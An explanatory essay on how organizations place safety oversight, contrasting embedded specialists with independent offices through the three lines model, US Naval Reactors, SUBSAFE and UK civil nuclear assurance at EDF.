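# Independent central safety oversight and safety staff embedded in delivery teams

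## What independent and embedded safety oversight mean

Organizations that run reactors, airlines, refineries or spacecraft employ people to work out what could go wrong. Some work inside the team that builds or operates the machine. Others work in a separate office that examines the team's work and, in some organizations, can delay it. Companies that train the most capable AI models face the same choice about where to place their safety staff.

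A week before a chemical plant restarts after a long maintenance shutdown, an engineer there might find that a new pipe layout may let pressure build faster than the relief valve can release it.

Suppose she belongs to the team running the restart. She probably caught the problem because she was in the room when a colleague rerouted the pipe. She knows why he did it, and by evening she can sketch a fix that slows the feed rate for now and adds a bigger valve at the next stop. But the restart manager, whose bonus depends on the date, writes her appraisal, and she would be delaying people she eats lunch with. Even if nobody orders her to keep quiet, she may rerun the calculation with more favorable assumptions.

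If she instead works in a safety office across the site, under a director with no stake in the restart date, she can write that the plant should not restart, and her pay will not suffer. She may also recognize the valve from two other plants. But the drawing may reach her on the last afternoon, or never, and she depends on the team to explain a layout it has worked with for months. If she objects without offering a fix, the restart manager will look for a way to proceed without her agreement.

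In the restart team, she counts as embedded safety staff, meaning a specialist who works inside a delivery team day to day, whoever she reports to. A delivery team is responsible for producing, operating or releasing something on time and within budget. In the separate office, she provides independent oversight, meaning checks by people whose reporting line, pay, budget and promotion do not depend on the team they check.

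Embedding describes where a safety specialist works and independence describes whom she depends on, so an organization can combine them. In the common hybrid, safety staff work alongside the delivery team but report to someone outside it. Andrew Hopkins, a consultant who analyses industrial accidents, argued for this arrangement in an interview with Kerin (2024), *Legislation has been Transformed, Organisations not so much*. He said that the technical people who understand a danger usually answer to fairly junior business managers, so their warnings go no further. He would keep them active in the business units but have them answer to a chief engineer or chief process safety officer, who answers to the chief executive. Senior people in that separate reporting line would judge their performance, and any bonuses would not depend on production, profit or cost cutting.

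Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets a stricter test in *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), a guide for its inspectors. ONR looks for a challenger with no line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier involvement in the ideas or decisions. An engineer who sits with the restart team and helped choose the feed rate fails the last condition, even if her boss is far removed from the team. ONR would call her an adviser. It wants embedded advisers to have a formal reporting line to the director accountable for nuclear safety, and it wants other people to do the challenging. A separate reporting line can achieve Hopkins's main aim, which is for warnings to reach the top, but it can't make someone independent of a decision she helped make.

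### The parts of independence

An organization can therefore grant some parts of independence while withholding others. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, which covers independent checks of software, follows the engineering body IEEE in separating technical, managerial and financial independence. A finer division helps for safety staff.

An organization chart shows the reporting line, the chain of managers who direct, appraise and promote a person. *Independent Oversight* (2024), a guide from the Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior executives in the UK nuclear industry, advises companies to keep overseers out of the operational line wherever possible and to give them a way to reach the chief executive or a board member when a serious concern remains unresolved. But people outside the reporting line can also influence appraisal and promotion. An engineer may report to a chief engineer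 on paper while a project leader supplies most of the comments for her review and will decide in two years whether she gets the job she wants.

A safety office's independence also depends on who controls its funding. In *How to design a safety organization* (2006), David Woods expected senior managers to try occasionally to dominate their safety office, so he wanted its funding to bypass headquarters. Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, had advised the investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident. The US National Academies, writing in 1993 about independent software checks, noted that critical deadlines call for more checking but, together with tight budgets, push managers to cut it.

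On access to information, the Safety Directors Forum would let overseers enter any area, question anyone and choose their own topics, and would require the top of the company to formally approve any exception. Even with this access, overseers can learn of a design change after the team has settled it.

Technical competence belongs on the list because a checker who must rely on the team's account of its own design is hardly independent of the team. The Forum wants overseers who can ask the right questions, which is harder than confirming answers to questions someone else chose. It encourages larger organizations to move overseers into operating jobs occasionally so that their knowledge stays current. An overseer who expects to return to operations, though, may be assessing her next boss. The Forum bars people from overseeing decisions they recently took part in, but that rule does not cover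 loyalty to teams they may join later.

Stop authority, the formal power to halt work or withhold approval until someone settles a safety concern, varies in strength. At the mild end, ONR expects overseers to be able to advise managers to halt an activity. It also suggests letters of concern that managers must answer formally, recording their reasons if they choose not to act. For large steps such as returning a plant to service, ONR's inspectors look for a hold point, a stage that work may not pass until the independent function agrees. Under what the Forum calls concurrence, an overseer gives an independent view on, say, a restart, and the responsible manager takes it into account but remains responsible for the decision. A company's report that its safety office "signs off" restarts could therefore mean that the office must agree, or only that the manager considers its view.

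### The three lines model

Auditors have a model of who checks whom, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The IIA introduced it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", revised it and renamed it the Three Lines Model in 2020, and revised it again in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. People in first-line roles deliver the product and own its risks. People in second-line roles provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on those risks. The third line, internal audit, tells the board how well everyone else is controlling those risks. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reported that the latest revision keeps this core structure.

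| Part of independence | First line: delivery | Second line: specialist support and challenge | Third line: internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Delivery managers | Senior management, sometimes with a direct line to the board | The board |
| Budget | Part of the delivery budget | Senior management usually sets it | The board approves the audit plan and its resources |
| Appraisal and promotion | Delivery managers decide | Varies; hybrids differ most here | The board hires and fires the chief auditor |
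| Access to information | Early and close, mostly on one project | Wider, if delivery teams share what they know | Unrestricted by right, often after the event |
| Technical competence | Deepest on the design itself | Specialist knowledge of the hazard | Audit method; design knowledge varies |
| Stop authority | The manager who owns the work can halt it | Only what management grants | None over operations; auditors report to the board |

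A safety office normally belongs to the second line. Norman Marks, a risk and governance specialist, firmly places it there in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* (2026), but he complains that the new wording is loose enough to include the finance department and arguably production supervisors. On that reading, an outsider can learn very little about an office's independence from the label "second line". In the 2020 text, the IIA stated plainly that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge are part of how management decides.

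Internal auditors, in the bottom row of the table, have the most independence, but they protect it by making no management decisions, so they cannot hold up a restart. The three lines model does not provide an independent checker who can also stop work, so a company that wants one has to give someone that power deliberately.

The model also allows hybrids. The IIA treats the lines as roles, not departments, and lets one person hold both first-line and second-line duties. Banks have gone furthest, with a "1.5" or "1B" line between the business and the central risk office. According to Risk.net's coverage under the heading *Three lines of defence*, some banks find that this line responds faster to risk, while supervisors remain divided. The standards body FMSB cautioned in *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) that split lines can dilute or fragment responsibility. At the chemical plant,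 for example, the restart manager and the central office might both assume that the embedded specialist has cleared the valve, while she believes she only gave an opinion.

### What each arrangement does well, and how it fails

The best argument for embedding is that it can catch problems early, when they are easier to fix. If someone spots the pressure problem while a colleague is still drawing the pipe, the colleague can redraw it, but fixing it a week before restart means a delay. ONR similarly says that sound early advice from advisers leaves fewer bad decisions for the independent check to catch. An embedded specialist also knows how people actually run the plant, which may differ from what the documents describe, and she can change the design herself instead of writing to somebody about it. Embedding also keeps the people who create the hazard responsible for it. A large separate office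 can tempt operators to treat safety as somebody else's work, which is presumably why ONR insists that neither advisers nor challengers may take over the line managers' primary responsibility.

The case for a separate safety office starts with the pressure to deliver, which never fully goes away. Woods observed that safety spending matters most when an organization can least afford it, so someone has to be able to argue for it when every delivery manager has good reasons to wait. A person whose targets include the restart date is badly placed to do that. A central office can also compare reports across projects. Staff at three plants may each dismiss an odd valve reading as a local quirk, and only someone who reads all three reports will notice that the design is faulty.

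Some direct evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How do organizational structures impact operational safety*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo examined three episodes at an oil and gas company, concluded that its decentralized structure had contributed to each bad outcome, and proposed more central and more independent control of risk. Three episodes at one company can show how a structure does harm, but not how often. Because Hopkins is one of the three researchers, the study is also not independent support for the design he recommends.

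Embedded staff typically fail through capture, meaning that they come to share the team's goals and judge hazards by how much delay the schedule allows. This seldom requires bad faith. According to Woods, people under production pressure gradually give up tasks that serve long-term goals such as safety. Signs that the safety margin is shrinking are scattered across several groups, so nobody in any one group has enough evidence to force a reassessment.

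A separate office is more likely to fail through ignorance, and then irrelevance. Woods called its predicament "cold water and an empty gun", because the office raises questions that stop progress but has little to offer when managers ask for help fixing the problem. Managers then steer decisions around it and leave it counting things that do not matter, which makes it even more ignorant. He also described a cycle in which the safety office becomes bolder after an accident, but production takes priority again as memories fade. Auditors recognize the danger too, and the IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) reminded boards that independence from management does not mean complete isolation.

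Woods argued that a safety office must be independent, involved, informed and informative, and he acknowledged that these requirements conflict. To keep the office involved, he suggested giving it real everyday decisions to make, such as what the technical standards should be and when to waive them. An office that owns the standards and must approve any departure from them is called a technical authority. Woods drew his four requirements from NASA's accidents and research on decision-making. He did not compare safety offices that had tried his approach with others that had not, so the requirements are closer to a design proposal than a finding.

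An organization can have both embedded advisers and a separate office, as ONR expects of nuclear operators. Having both costs more, and the second check adds little when both groups overlook the same hazard because they rely on the same data and assumptions.

### Safety cases and outside regulators

Much of what these people argue over is in the safety case, a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the chemical plant, the main claim might be that the reactor can restart without bursting. That claim depends on a second one, that the relief valve can cope with the fastest credible rise in pressure, which is supported by calculations and test results. When a colleague reroutes the pipe, a good safety case lets the engineer see which of those calculations no longer apply.

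British nuclear operators' licences require them to have adequate arrangements for producing, assessing and periodically reviewing safety cases. Usually only the people closest to the design know enough to write the case, but they are also the people who most want it to come out well. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore look for peer review of new cases and of changes to old ones, in proportion to the hazard. Without real challenge, a safety case can become mere paperwork, as happened before Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

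All the checkers described so far, including the auditors, work for the company. They provide internal assurance, which means that staff outside the line of delivery inspect and review their own organization. The company's leaders write the mandate for internal assurance and can expand, underfund or abolish it. An external regulator works for the state under powers set by law, and no chief executive can reassign its inspectors. Some UK nuclear operators nevertheless call their own overseers "internal regulation". Hopkins described the regulator's task as verifying that an operator has analysed its major hazards adequately and follows its own controls, but he thought that regulators lack the resources to do this fully. Company staff are on site every day and can look at a plan long before anyone submits it for approval.

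Regulators and internal oversight rely on each other more than their legal separation suggests. According to the Safety Directors Forum, one benefit of strong internal oversight is that regulators can stand back from detailed tasks, and ONR uses its confidence in an operator's internal challenge to decide where to send inspectors. If an internal office looks strong but is weak, the company could therefore lose a check while the regulator also watches less closely.

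Titles and organization charts are of little help in determining whether an organization's safety oversight was independent or embedded. Four questions are more useful: who employed, paid and promoted the safety staff; what they could see, and how early; what they could stop, and whether they ever did; and what happened.

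## US Naval Reactors: one central technical authority with field representatives

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for the reactors in the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Its director selects the engineers, hears from representatives at every nuclear shipyard and laboratory, and settles technical disputes that the engineers cannot settle themselves. The director also has to deliver working reactors to the fleet, so one person is responsible for both safety and delivery. Advocates of independent oversight would normally warn against this arrangement.

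### One director in two departments

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the program in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. The Navy operated the ships but the Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear research, so he obtained authority in both. When he retired in 1982, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement. Under the order, one person heads the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's role (Reagan Library, 1982). The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion and serves an eight-year term. Within the Navy, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer. The director also has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy.

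The two secretaries can end the director's term early only if both agree, so a Navy secretary who wanted a more compliant director would have to persuade another department. Congress also gave the order the force of law in 1984 and again in 1999. It moved the provision within the US Code in December 2025, but the order remains in force until changed by law, according to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). A president therefore can't cancel it with another order. Few corporate safety offices have comparable protection from the people above them.

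The director is responsible for research, design, construction, operation, maintenance and disposal, including writing and enforcing the program's own safety standards. One argument for combining these responsibilities is that engineers have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. Bowman (2003), then the director, told the House Science Committee in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* that a junior engineer who works on a component for a new reactor often ends up responsible for the same system in service. The committee was looking for lessons for NASA after the Columbia accident board had cited Naval Reactors as a model.

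### How a technical question travels

Much of what is publicly known about how the program works internally comes from the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange, in which a NASA team studied the Navy's submarine programs. Its second volume (NASA, 2003) is about Naval Reactors. A senior Naval Reactors official helped write and check that volume, so it is probably a better guide to how the process should work than to how it works when things go wrong. Some details may also have changed since.

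Suppose a shipyard overhauling a submarine finds that a replacement pump vibrates slightly more than its specification allows. An engineer at the yard can call the responsible engineer at headquarters, but official decisions need a written record. One of the program's laboratories studies the problem and writes a recommendation. The laboratory must reach its own view without first asking headquarters to agree, and if any of its engineers dissent, it must explain in the recommendation why it rejected their view.

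At headquarters, the recommendation goes to the engineer responsible for that kind of pump. This engineer collects comments from other specialists, decides whether to approve, amend or reject the recommendation, and writes a reply. The reply then circulates, on what staff call a "tissue", to everyone who must agree to it. For the pump, that might include the fluid systems and materials sections and the project officer for the submarine. Anyone who receives a copy can ask the author to add a missing specialist. Those who concur must be satisfied with the overall action as well as the part in their own discipline, so a materials engineer who accepts the choice of metal can't concur while doubting the bearing.

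The director receives a pink copy at the same time and can hold the letter until its author explains it. If the engineers and their section heads still disagree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director hears the case and either decides or orders more analysis. If the reply changes substantially, the author has to go back to everyone who accepted the earlier version. Headquarters sends the final letter to the laboratory or shipyard and expects people there to object if they see a technical mistake.

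A departure from a requirement therefore needs approval from the headquarters engineers who own the requirement, and the director has final authority. Neither the yard nor the project officer can waive the requirement. The project officer has to consider the submarine's schedule, but is only one of several people with a say in the decision. On the space shuttle at that time, by contrast, the program manager could grant a waiver over the objections of engineering and safety directors, who could appeal the decision but not veto it.

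Some decisions during reactor tests on a newly built ship can't wait for headquarters, so a joint group approves test documents on the spot. Its members come from the shipyard, the crew, the design laboratory and the local Naval Reactors office, and they must all agree. Each person they assign to monitor the plant can stop an operation that looks unsafe. But the director personally gives permission to start the reactor's first chain reaction, after a headquarters team has examined the crew.

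### The field representatives

Naval Reactors has its own offices at the shipyards, laboratories, training sites and other major facilities. In 2003 these offices had about 240 staff, including roughly 70 at each of two laboratories and 6 to 20 at each shipyard. All of them count as headquarters staff. Senior people from headquarters run the offices and often return to headquarters to fill the program's top jobs. A representative who wants a promotion therefore has much more reason to impress the director than to please the shipyard.

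At a shipyard, most of the field staff are naval officers who once operated reactors as enlisted sailors. They watch the work, usually unannounced and on any of the three daily shifts, and they can stop an unsafe operation. For lesser problems they file a deficiency report, and the manager responsible must reply with a corrective action, within one week at the laboratories. The representatives are unusual in that they see the work as early as embedded safety staff would, but report outside the shipyard and can halt a job rather than only advise against it.

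The field representatives' reports to headquarters matter as much as their power to stop work. The head of each field office speaks privately with the director at least every two weeks, and the head and technical assistants also write to the director every two weeks. Each writer must discuss the letter's subject with the responsible headquarters engineers, so a complaint can't sit unread in the director's office. The laboratory contractors' general managers also write every two weeks, and captains of nuclear ships write monthly during major maintenance and quarterly otherwise. When a submarine is in overhaul, the director can compare the captain's account with the field representative's, so a shipyard would have to hide a problem from both of them.

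Headquarters also sends about 20 senior people to audit each nuclear shipyard every two years. The engineer who wrote a requirement is expected to join the audit to see how workers apply it. The auditors compare their findings with the yard's own assessment and mark the yard down for problems it missed.

The way contractors are paid supports the same arrangement. In 2003 the main contractors received their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses or other incentive awards, so the laboratories had little to gain financially from approving a design early. This is close to what Hopkins wanted for safety engineers, except that Naval Reactors applied it to the companies doing the design work.

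### Safety without a safety department

Bowman told Congress that safety at Naval Reactors was everyone's responsibility and that no separate safety department imposed oversight on the rest of the organization. He was rejecting the view of Naval Reactors as a powerful central safety office, which the description so far suggests. He called safety "mainstreamed". To explain the term, he recalled telling a gathering of equal opportunity staff that he planned to put them out of their jobs, because a good organization would not need specialists to remind managers to do what was right.

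He did, however, keep a small section for reactor safety analysis. Its staff maintained the computer models, kept in touch with the civilian regulator and remembered past problems. They also watched for colleagues gradually coming to accept threats to safety as normal. The head of the section reported directly to the director. He managed no reactor system, so he was relatively free from pressure to trade safety against cost. But the section had no special veto, and its disagreements with other sections went up to the director like any other dispute.

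The apparent contradiction comes mostly from not specifying who is independent of whom. Naval Reactors is independent of the shipyards, the contractors and the ships' crews, and can overrule all of them on reactor matters. But inside headquarters, the engineers who design and buy the equipment are also responsible for its safety. The NASA team rated independence on a scale from 0, for a project manager's own checkers, to 5, for an outside body with its own funding. It gave the head of the reactor safety section a 2 because he was outside the design work but still reported to the top of the program.

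The team also described an "independence dilemma", in which people further from a project tend to know less about it. Naval Reactors addressed this by having one laboratory, Bettis or Knolls, review the other's designs. The Department of Energy owned both, but different contractors ran them, so each had competent engineers who had not worked on the design under review. The program now describes them as parts of a single Naval Nuclear Laboratory. If the same managers run both sites, the cross-check may be weaker now.

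### SUBSAFE divides what Naval Reactors combines

The Navy chose a different structure for the rest of the submarine. USS Thresher sank during a test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a failed pipe joint had let seawater into the engine room and the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to drive the boat to the surface. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program to keep seawater out of submarines and make sure they can recover from flooding.

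NASA (2002) had examined SUBSAFE in the first volume of the benchmarking exchange. At the same 2003 hearing as Bowman, Sullivan (2003) explained that his ship design and engineering directorate was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. Program managers, who were responsible for building or overhauling submarines, could choose only among options the technical authority had found acceptable. A separate division checked compliance.

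| Task | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing cost and schedule | Project officers under the director | Program managers for construction or overhaul |
| Owning technical requirements | Engineering sections under the director | The Navy's chief engineer for ships |
| Checking compliance | Field offices and headquarters audits, reporting to the director | A submarine safety and quality assurance division |
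| Settling disputes | The director | An assistant secretary of the Navy for new submarines; the head of the ship systems command for overhauls |

SUBSAFE's separation was also imperfect, since its compliance division sat in the same directorate as the managers of submarine overhauls. Still, the NASA team ranked it one step more independent than Naval Reactors' safety section and suggested it as a model for stronger safety audits at NASA. The team also noticed that on paper the space shuttle program resembled Naval Reactors more than it resembled SUBSAFE, because the shuttle program and Naval Reactors both largely settled technical disputes within their own management line.

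That weakens the case for crediting Naval Reactors' record to its organization chart. The shuttle program had a similar structure and lost two crews. SUBSAFE had a different one and has done well. The Navy has lost one submarine since Thresher, USS Scorpion in 1968, which it had not yet certified under SUBSAFE. Although their structures differ, in both Navy programs the manager responsible for the schedule can't waive a technical requirement alone, and the people checking a shipyard don't work for it.

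The NASA team warned that each independent person who can veto a decision takes some authority, and with it some accountability, from the project manager. Responsibility then moves up to whoever can settle the dispute. Naval Reactors keeps that person close to the engineering, while SUBSAFE disputes can end up with an official who has many other duties.

### The safety record

Bowman told Congress in 2003 that the program had never had a reactor accident, and the program still describes its operating record as safe. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 operating reactors in December 2024. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, later put total operating experience at more than 7,700 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Admiral William Houston, the current director, said in the American Nuclear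 Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) that the program's nuclear-powered ships had traveled more than 179 million miles.

Mileage is a poor measure of reactor safety because a reactor can fail in port. Reactor-years are a better measure, but 7,700 of them without an accident are not many. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, that record is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of about one accident in every 2,600 reactor-years. For a fleet of 97 reactors, that would mean an accident roughly every 26 years. The record is enough to rule out a dangerous program, but not to show that this way of organizing safety is better than a reasonably good alternative. "No reactor accident" also leaves out the loss of Thresher, which the reactor did not cause, although its shutdown may have contributed to the crew's deaths.

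Radiation exposure gives a finer measure. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reported that no one in the program had received a radiation dose above 2 rem in any year since 1980. The federal limit for workers is 5 rem a year. Total exposure in 2025 was about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although the Navy had 17 percent more nuclear ships in operation and about three times as many in overhaul. Bowman described the basic organization as largely unchanged since Rickover's day, so its structure alone does not explain the fall. Most of it must have come from better shielding, procedures and practice within the organization, which may have encouraged those improvements.

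### Other explanations

The program chooses its people with unusual care. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told senators that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did. In 2003 new headquarters engineers committed to five years and spent six months on a graduate-level nuclear course. Bowman's section heads averaged more than 25 years in the program. Another organization could copy the field offices but might still be unable to find or keep such people.

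Naval Reactors and its laboratories also work only on naval propulsion, and in 2003 the program relied on 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which got much of their income from it. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), a federal body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, congratulated Naval Reactors on its record, it quoted congressional auditors on the program's focused mission, strong leadership and clear authority. The Board added that the program's radiation exposure was significantly lower than in the Department of Energy's work as a whole. This comparison is within one department, but it doesn't control for the type of work, which differs greatly between a submarine reactor and a weapons plant.

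Steady funding also helps. Bowman said that his engineers identified technically acceptable solutions before considering cost and schedule, and that he asked for more time or money when they needed it. That policy is easier to follow when Congress usually approves such requests. Houston credited Congress's historical support, but he also described facilities dating from the late 1940s, about $7 billion in environmental liabilities and growing competition for staff.

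Conservative design may matter most. Naval reactors are self-regulating to some extent, have duplicate equipment and give operators time to respond. The NASA team judged that reactor failures were unlikely to cause major damage quickly, whereas shuttle failures could soon become catastrophic. A system of letters, dissents and headquarters reviews suits a technology where people usually have time to consider a problem. The Navy had also installed 27 plant designs in 210 ships by 2003, which let its engineers learn from repeated use.

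These explanations are partly connected to the structure. The executive order gives the director authority over design, training and staff, and a director responsible for a reactor throughout its life has good reason to ask for generous safety margins. But the single mission and the patience of Congress come largely from outside it. In a 2003 hearing transcript from the Department of Energy, a Naval Reactors representative warned the Safety Board that the program's lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience.

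### Lapses and self-regulation

In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine USS Hampton after finding that sailors had skipped checks on the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014 it discovered that sailors at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers to an examination that qualified them as instructors. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years, and routine checks had missed it until a sailor who was offered the answers reported it. The Navy expelled at least 34 people. Neither episode caused a reactor accident, but both corrupted evidence that the program's checks depend on.

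Critics can reasonably object that the program largely regulates itself. The director writes the safety standards, enforces them and approves the published radiation figures. Congress bars spending on Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing of the Department of Energy's defense facilities, under a provision reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025). The Commission, which licenses civil reactors, reviews new naval reactor designs, and environmental regulators inspect some of the program's other work, but much of the rest is classified.

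The best outside check on record dates from the early 1990s. Congressional auditors spent 14 months examining the program's laboratories and land-based reactors, with full access to staff and files. They read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports, which mostly described minor problems such as blown fuses and loose wires, and told Congress they had found no significant deficiencies. The findings support the program's account, but the investigation is more than 30 years old and did not cover ships at sea.

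Self-regulation also increases the risk that two checkers will overlook a hazard for the same reason. Nearly all of Bowman's headquarters staff had joined straight from college, taken the same courses and learned from the same senior engineers. The program tries to counter this by demanding dissent and studying other organizations' disasters. By 2003, more than 5,000 people had taken its three-hour seminar on the Challenger accident. But the instructors and the audience came from the same program, and if they shared a mistaken assumption about a reactor, very few outsiders would have enough access to notice.

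## Independent nuclear assurance inside civil nuclear operators

Civil nuclear operators in Britain have less freedom than Naval Reactors because they need a site licence from the regulator, ONR. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence and can order operators to stop work. But it can't watch every job, so the operators also employ people to challenge their own managers.

### How a proposal gets checked

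Suppose engineers at a power station want to run a reactor for three years between boiler inspections instead of two. They have to write a safety case for the longer interval, and their own managers should be the first to reject it if it is weak. Later checks do not relieve the company that holds the licence of its legal responsibility for safety, or the station director of the duty to carry out the company's safety policy on the site.

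A reviewer who had no part in the proposal then examines it, a step some operators call independent nuclear safety assessment. ONR accepts a reviewer who has another job in the company, as long as she answers, while reviewing, to someone who isn't responsible for getting the proposal through. She may still be short of time, because oversight staff don't control when a safety case reaches them, as the Safety Directors Forum acknowledges. If the engineers finish late and the decision date stays fixed, she has less time for the review.

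A change that matters enough to safety goes next to the nuclear safety committee, which Licence Condition 13 requires every operator to have. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* sets out the committee's rules. It needs at least seven members, and five, including one independent of the operator, must attend each meeting. ONR approves the terms of reference, can block an appointment and receives a full record within 14 days of each meeting.

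The test of independence is mainly financial. Anyone who benefits from the operator beyond the committee fee does not count as independent, which excludes employees, directors, consultants and contractors. A retired employee may join, but not as the only independent member. The condition requires only one independent member, so an operator could fill the other six seats with its own staff. ONR relies on its inspectors to look for a better balance.

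The committee has no veto, and ONR tells operators not to ask the committee to approve proposals because that would undermine its role as an adviser. Its influence comes from the rule that an operator intending to reject its advice must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give reasons. A station director who wanted the third year between boiler inspections against the committee's advice would therefore have to justify it to ONR, which can shut the reactor.

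The operator must tell ONR that it has disregarded a member's comment only if the comment counts as "advice", which ONR defines narrowly as points that, if ignored, could seriously harm safety or breach the licence. The duty to notify ONR therefore depends on how the minutes describe the comment. ONR's *EDF NGL Corporate and Fleetwide* (2024) reported open and robust challenge in the committee at EDF, which runs all of Britain's operating nuclear power stations, and gave a green rating. But the inspector also found that the minutes could be clearer about whether the company was seeking advice or only sharing information, and about what advice the members had given.

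### The internal inspectors

A committee mostly sees what managers show it, so operators also have internal inspectors, often called "independent nuclear assurance", to find out what is happening in the plant. No licence condition mentions these inspectors. Licence Condition 17 requires an adequate management system, which the Safety Directors Forum says is generally read as including some assurance outside line management. ONR would ordinarily expect operators to have such a function, but its guide to independent challenge is not legally binding.

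The current version of the Forum's guide, published in March 2025, divides inspectors' work into routine surveillance and planned assessments. Routine surveillance means attending station meetings, reading logs and talking to staff, which lets inspectors pick up worries that nobody has written down. For planned assessments, they examine a chosen subject against stated criteria, and the managers concerned can comment on the draft report. The Forum suggests planning three to five years ahead while keeping some staff time free for surprises.

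When a station manager rejects a finding, the inspector escalates it through the oversight function's managers. ONR expects that function to report to the most senior nuclear safety director and, through that director, to have direct access to the board. Inspectors also have a direct route to the chief executive or a board member, which the Forum expects them to need only very rarely.

Reporting to the board through the safety director is a weak point in the design. If the director softens a message, the board may never learn that a stronger version existed. ONR partly guards against this by looking for non-executive directors who can commission their own advice, and for boards that track actions arising from independent challenge to completion.

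The Forum's working group has agreed a common set of skills for oversight staff, and the March 2025 version of the guide notes a new professional qualification through the Nuclear Institute. Both cover questioning, judgement and reporting. They leave technical knowledge to each company, so a qualified inspector may not know much about a particular technical area, such as boilers. The Forum suggests either training specialists in oversight or training overseers in a specialism, and bringing in outside experts where neither is practical.

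Rotation is harder to get right. The Forum recommends sending overseers into operating jobs, bringing people in on secondment, moving staff between roles inside the function, and recruiting people from outside the location they will oversee. Staff who come straight from the control room know which procedures people follow in practice, but they can't independently assess the ones they helped to write.

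More questionably, the Forum tells oversight teams to understand their directors' "appetite" for challenge, and sees no point in pushing a company toward excellence if it only aspires to comply with the rules. Directors with low ambitions are the ones who most need an inspector with higher standards. The advice does make practical sense, because inspectors achieve little if nobody listens to them.

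### EDF's arrangement

The fullest public description of EDF's system is in *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026). ONR wrote the report for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) with contributions from EDF, so the description is partly EDF's own.

EDF's Independent Nuclear Assurance (INA) function keeps permanent inspectors at each station who belong to the corporate center. They inspect the plant and its procedures, report regularly to the station director, and take concerns higher if they think the response is too limited or too slow. Like the Naval Reactors field representatives, they observe work on site and answer to an office elsewhere, but their described role is to advise and escalate, not to stop a job themselves.

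EDF's 2025 advertisement *Independent Nuclear Assurance Site Evaluator* was for a full-time job at Dungeness B, which no longer generates power and is removing its fuel. The duties included inspections, emergency exercises and support for authorizing key staff. EDF preferred people with several years of operating experience and offered between £61,730 and £110,723 under its own pay agreement. The inspectors are therefore independent of the station but not of EDF. EDF also promoted the chance to move around the company, which could mean a job under the managers they inspect.

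INA belongs to a directorate under the Safety and Assurance Director, who is outside the operational reporting line. This director also reports to an Inspector General in the wider EDF group, who publishes an annual report on nuclear safety. If the British company's managing director tried to silence the safety director, the Inspector General, who is outside that company, could hear about it.

The directorate also includes the specialists who advise stations on radiation, fire and industrial safety. If they recommended a fire barrier and an INA inspector later found it inadequate, the director would be responsible for both the advice and the criticism. EDF keeps the two kinds of staff in separate groups, as ONR wants, but at the director's level the separation depends on one person.

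EDF Energy's *Corporate Governance Statement* (2025) recorded that the Safety and Assurance Director joined the board in 2024. Three independent advisors also challenged the board, and ONR meets such advisors directly, so it doesn't have to rely on the executives' account. ONR watched a board meeting in May 2024, and its *EDF NGL Corporate and Fleetwide* (2025) described the governance of safety as effective. The board received a report from INA every six months and clearly took it seriously. Future meetings would also include a formal response from the business to the points INA had raised, which ONR called an important development. This suggests that the board had previously heard INA's concerns without a formal reply from the managers responsible.

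Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) created a comparable body, the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office, in 2013, after the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The office reported to the board, and its first head was John Crofts, a British nuclear safety specialist. As an outsider, he was less likely to share the company's old assumption that its reactors were already safe enough. But in 2021 Japan's regulator barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of serious security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room. The ban lasted until the end of 2023. It suggests that having safety inspectors report directly to the board had not made the whole organization careful, though it doesn't prove that the office failed at its own task, since security was not its main subject.

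### Recent findings in Britain

EDF's record since 2023 is a modest test of the British arrangement. In November 2023, after a reactor at Torness in Scotland shut down for refueling, four of its eight gas circulators, which push coolant through the reactor, initially failed to run on their variable speed drives. The other four kept the reactor cool enough. DESNZ reported that the event was rated level 2 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs to 7. Investigators found that EDF had not promptly made the corrections identified after a similar event earlier that year.

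Internal inspectors' ordinary work includes checking that managers have completed such corrections. They may have pressed for these ones without success, or they may have overlooked the delay. An outsider can't tell which without INA's own reports from those months. If the inspectors had warned about the delay, EDF needed a stronger way to make managers respond, but more authority would not have helped inspectors who hadn't noticed it.

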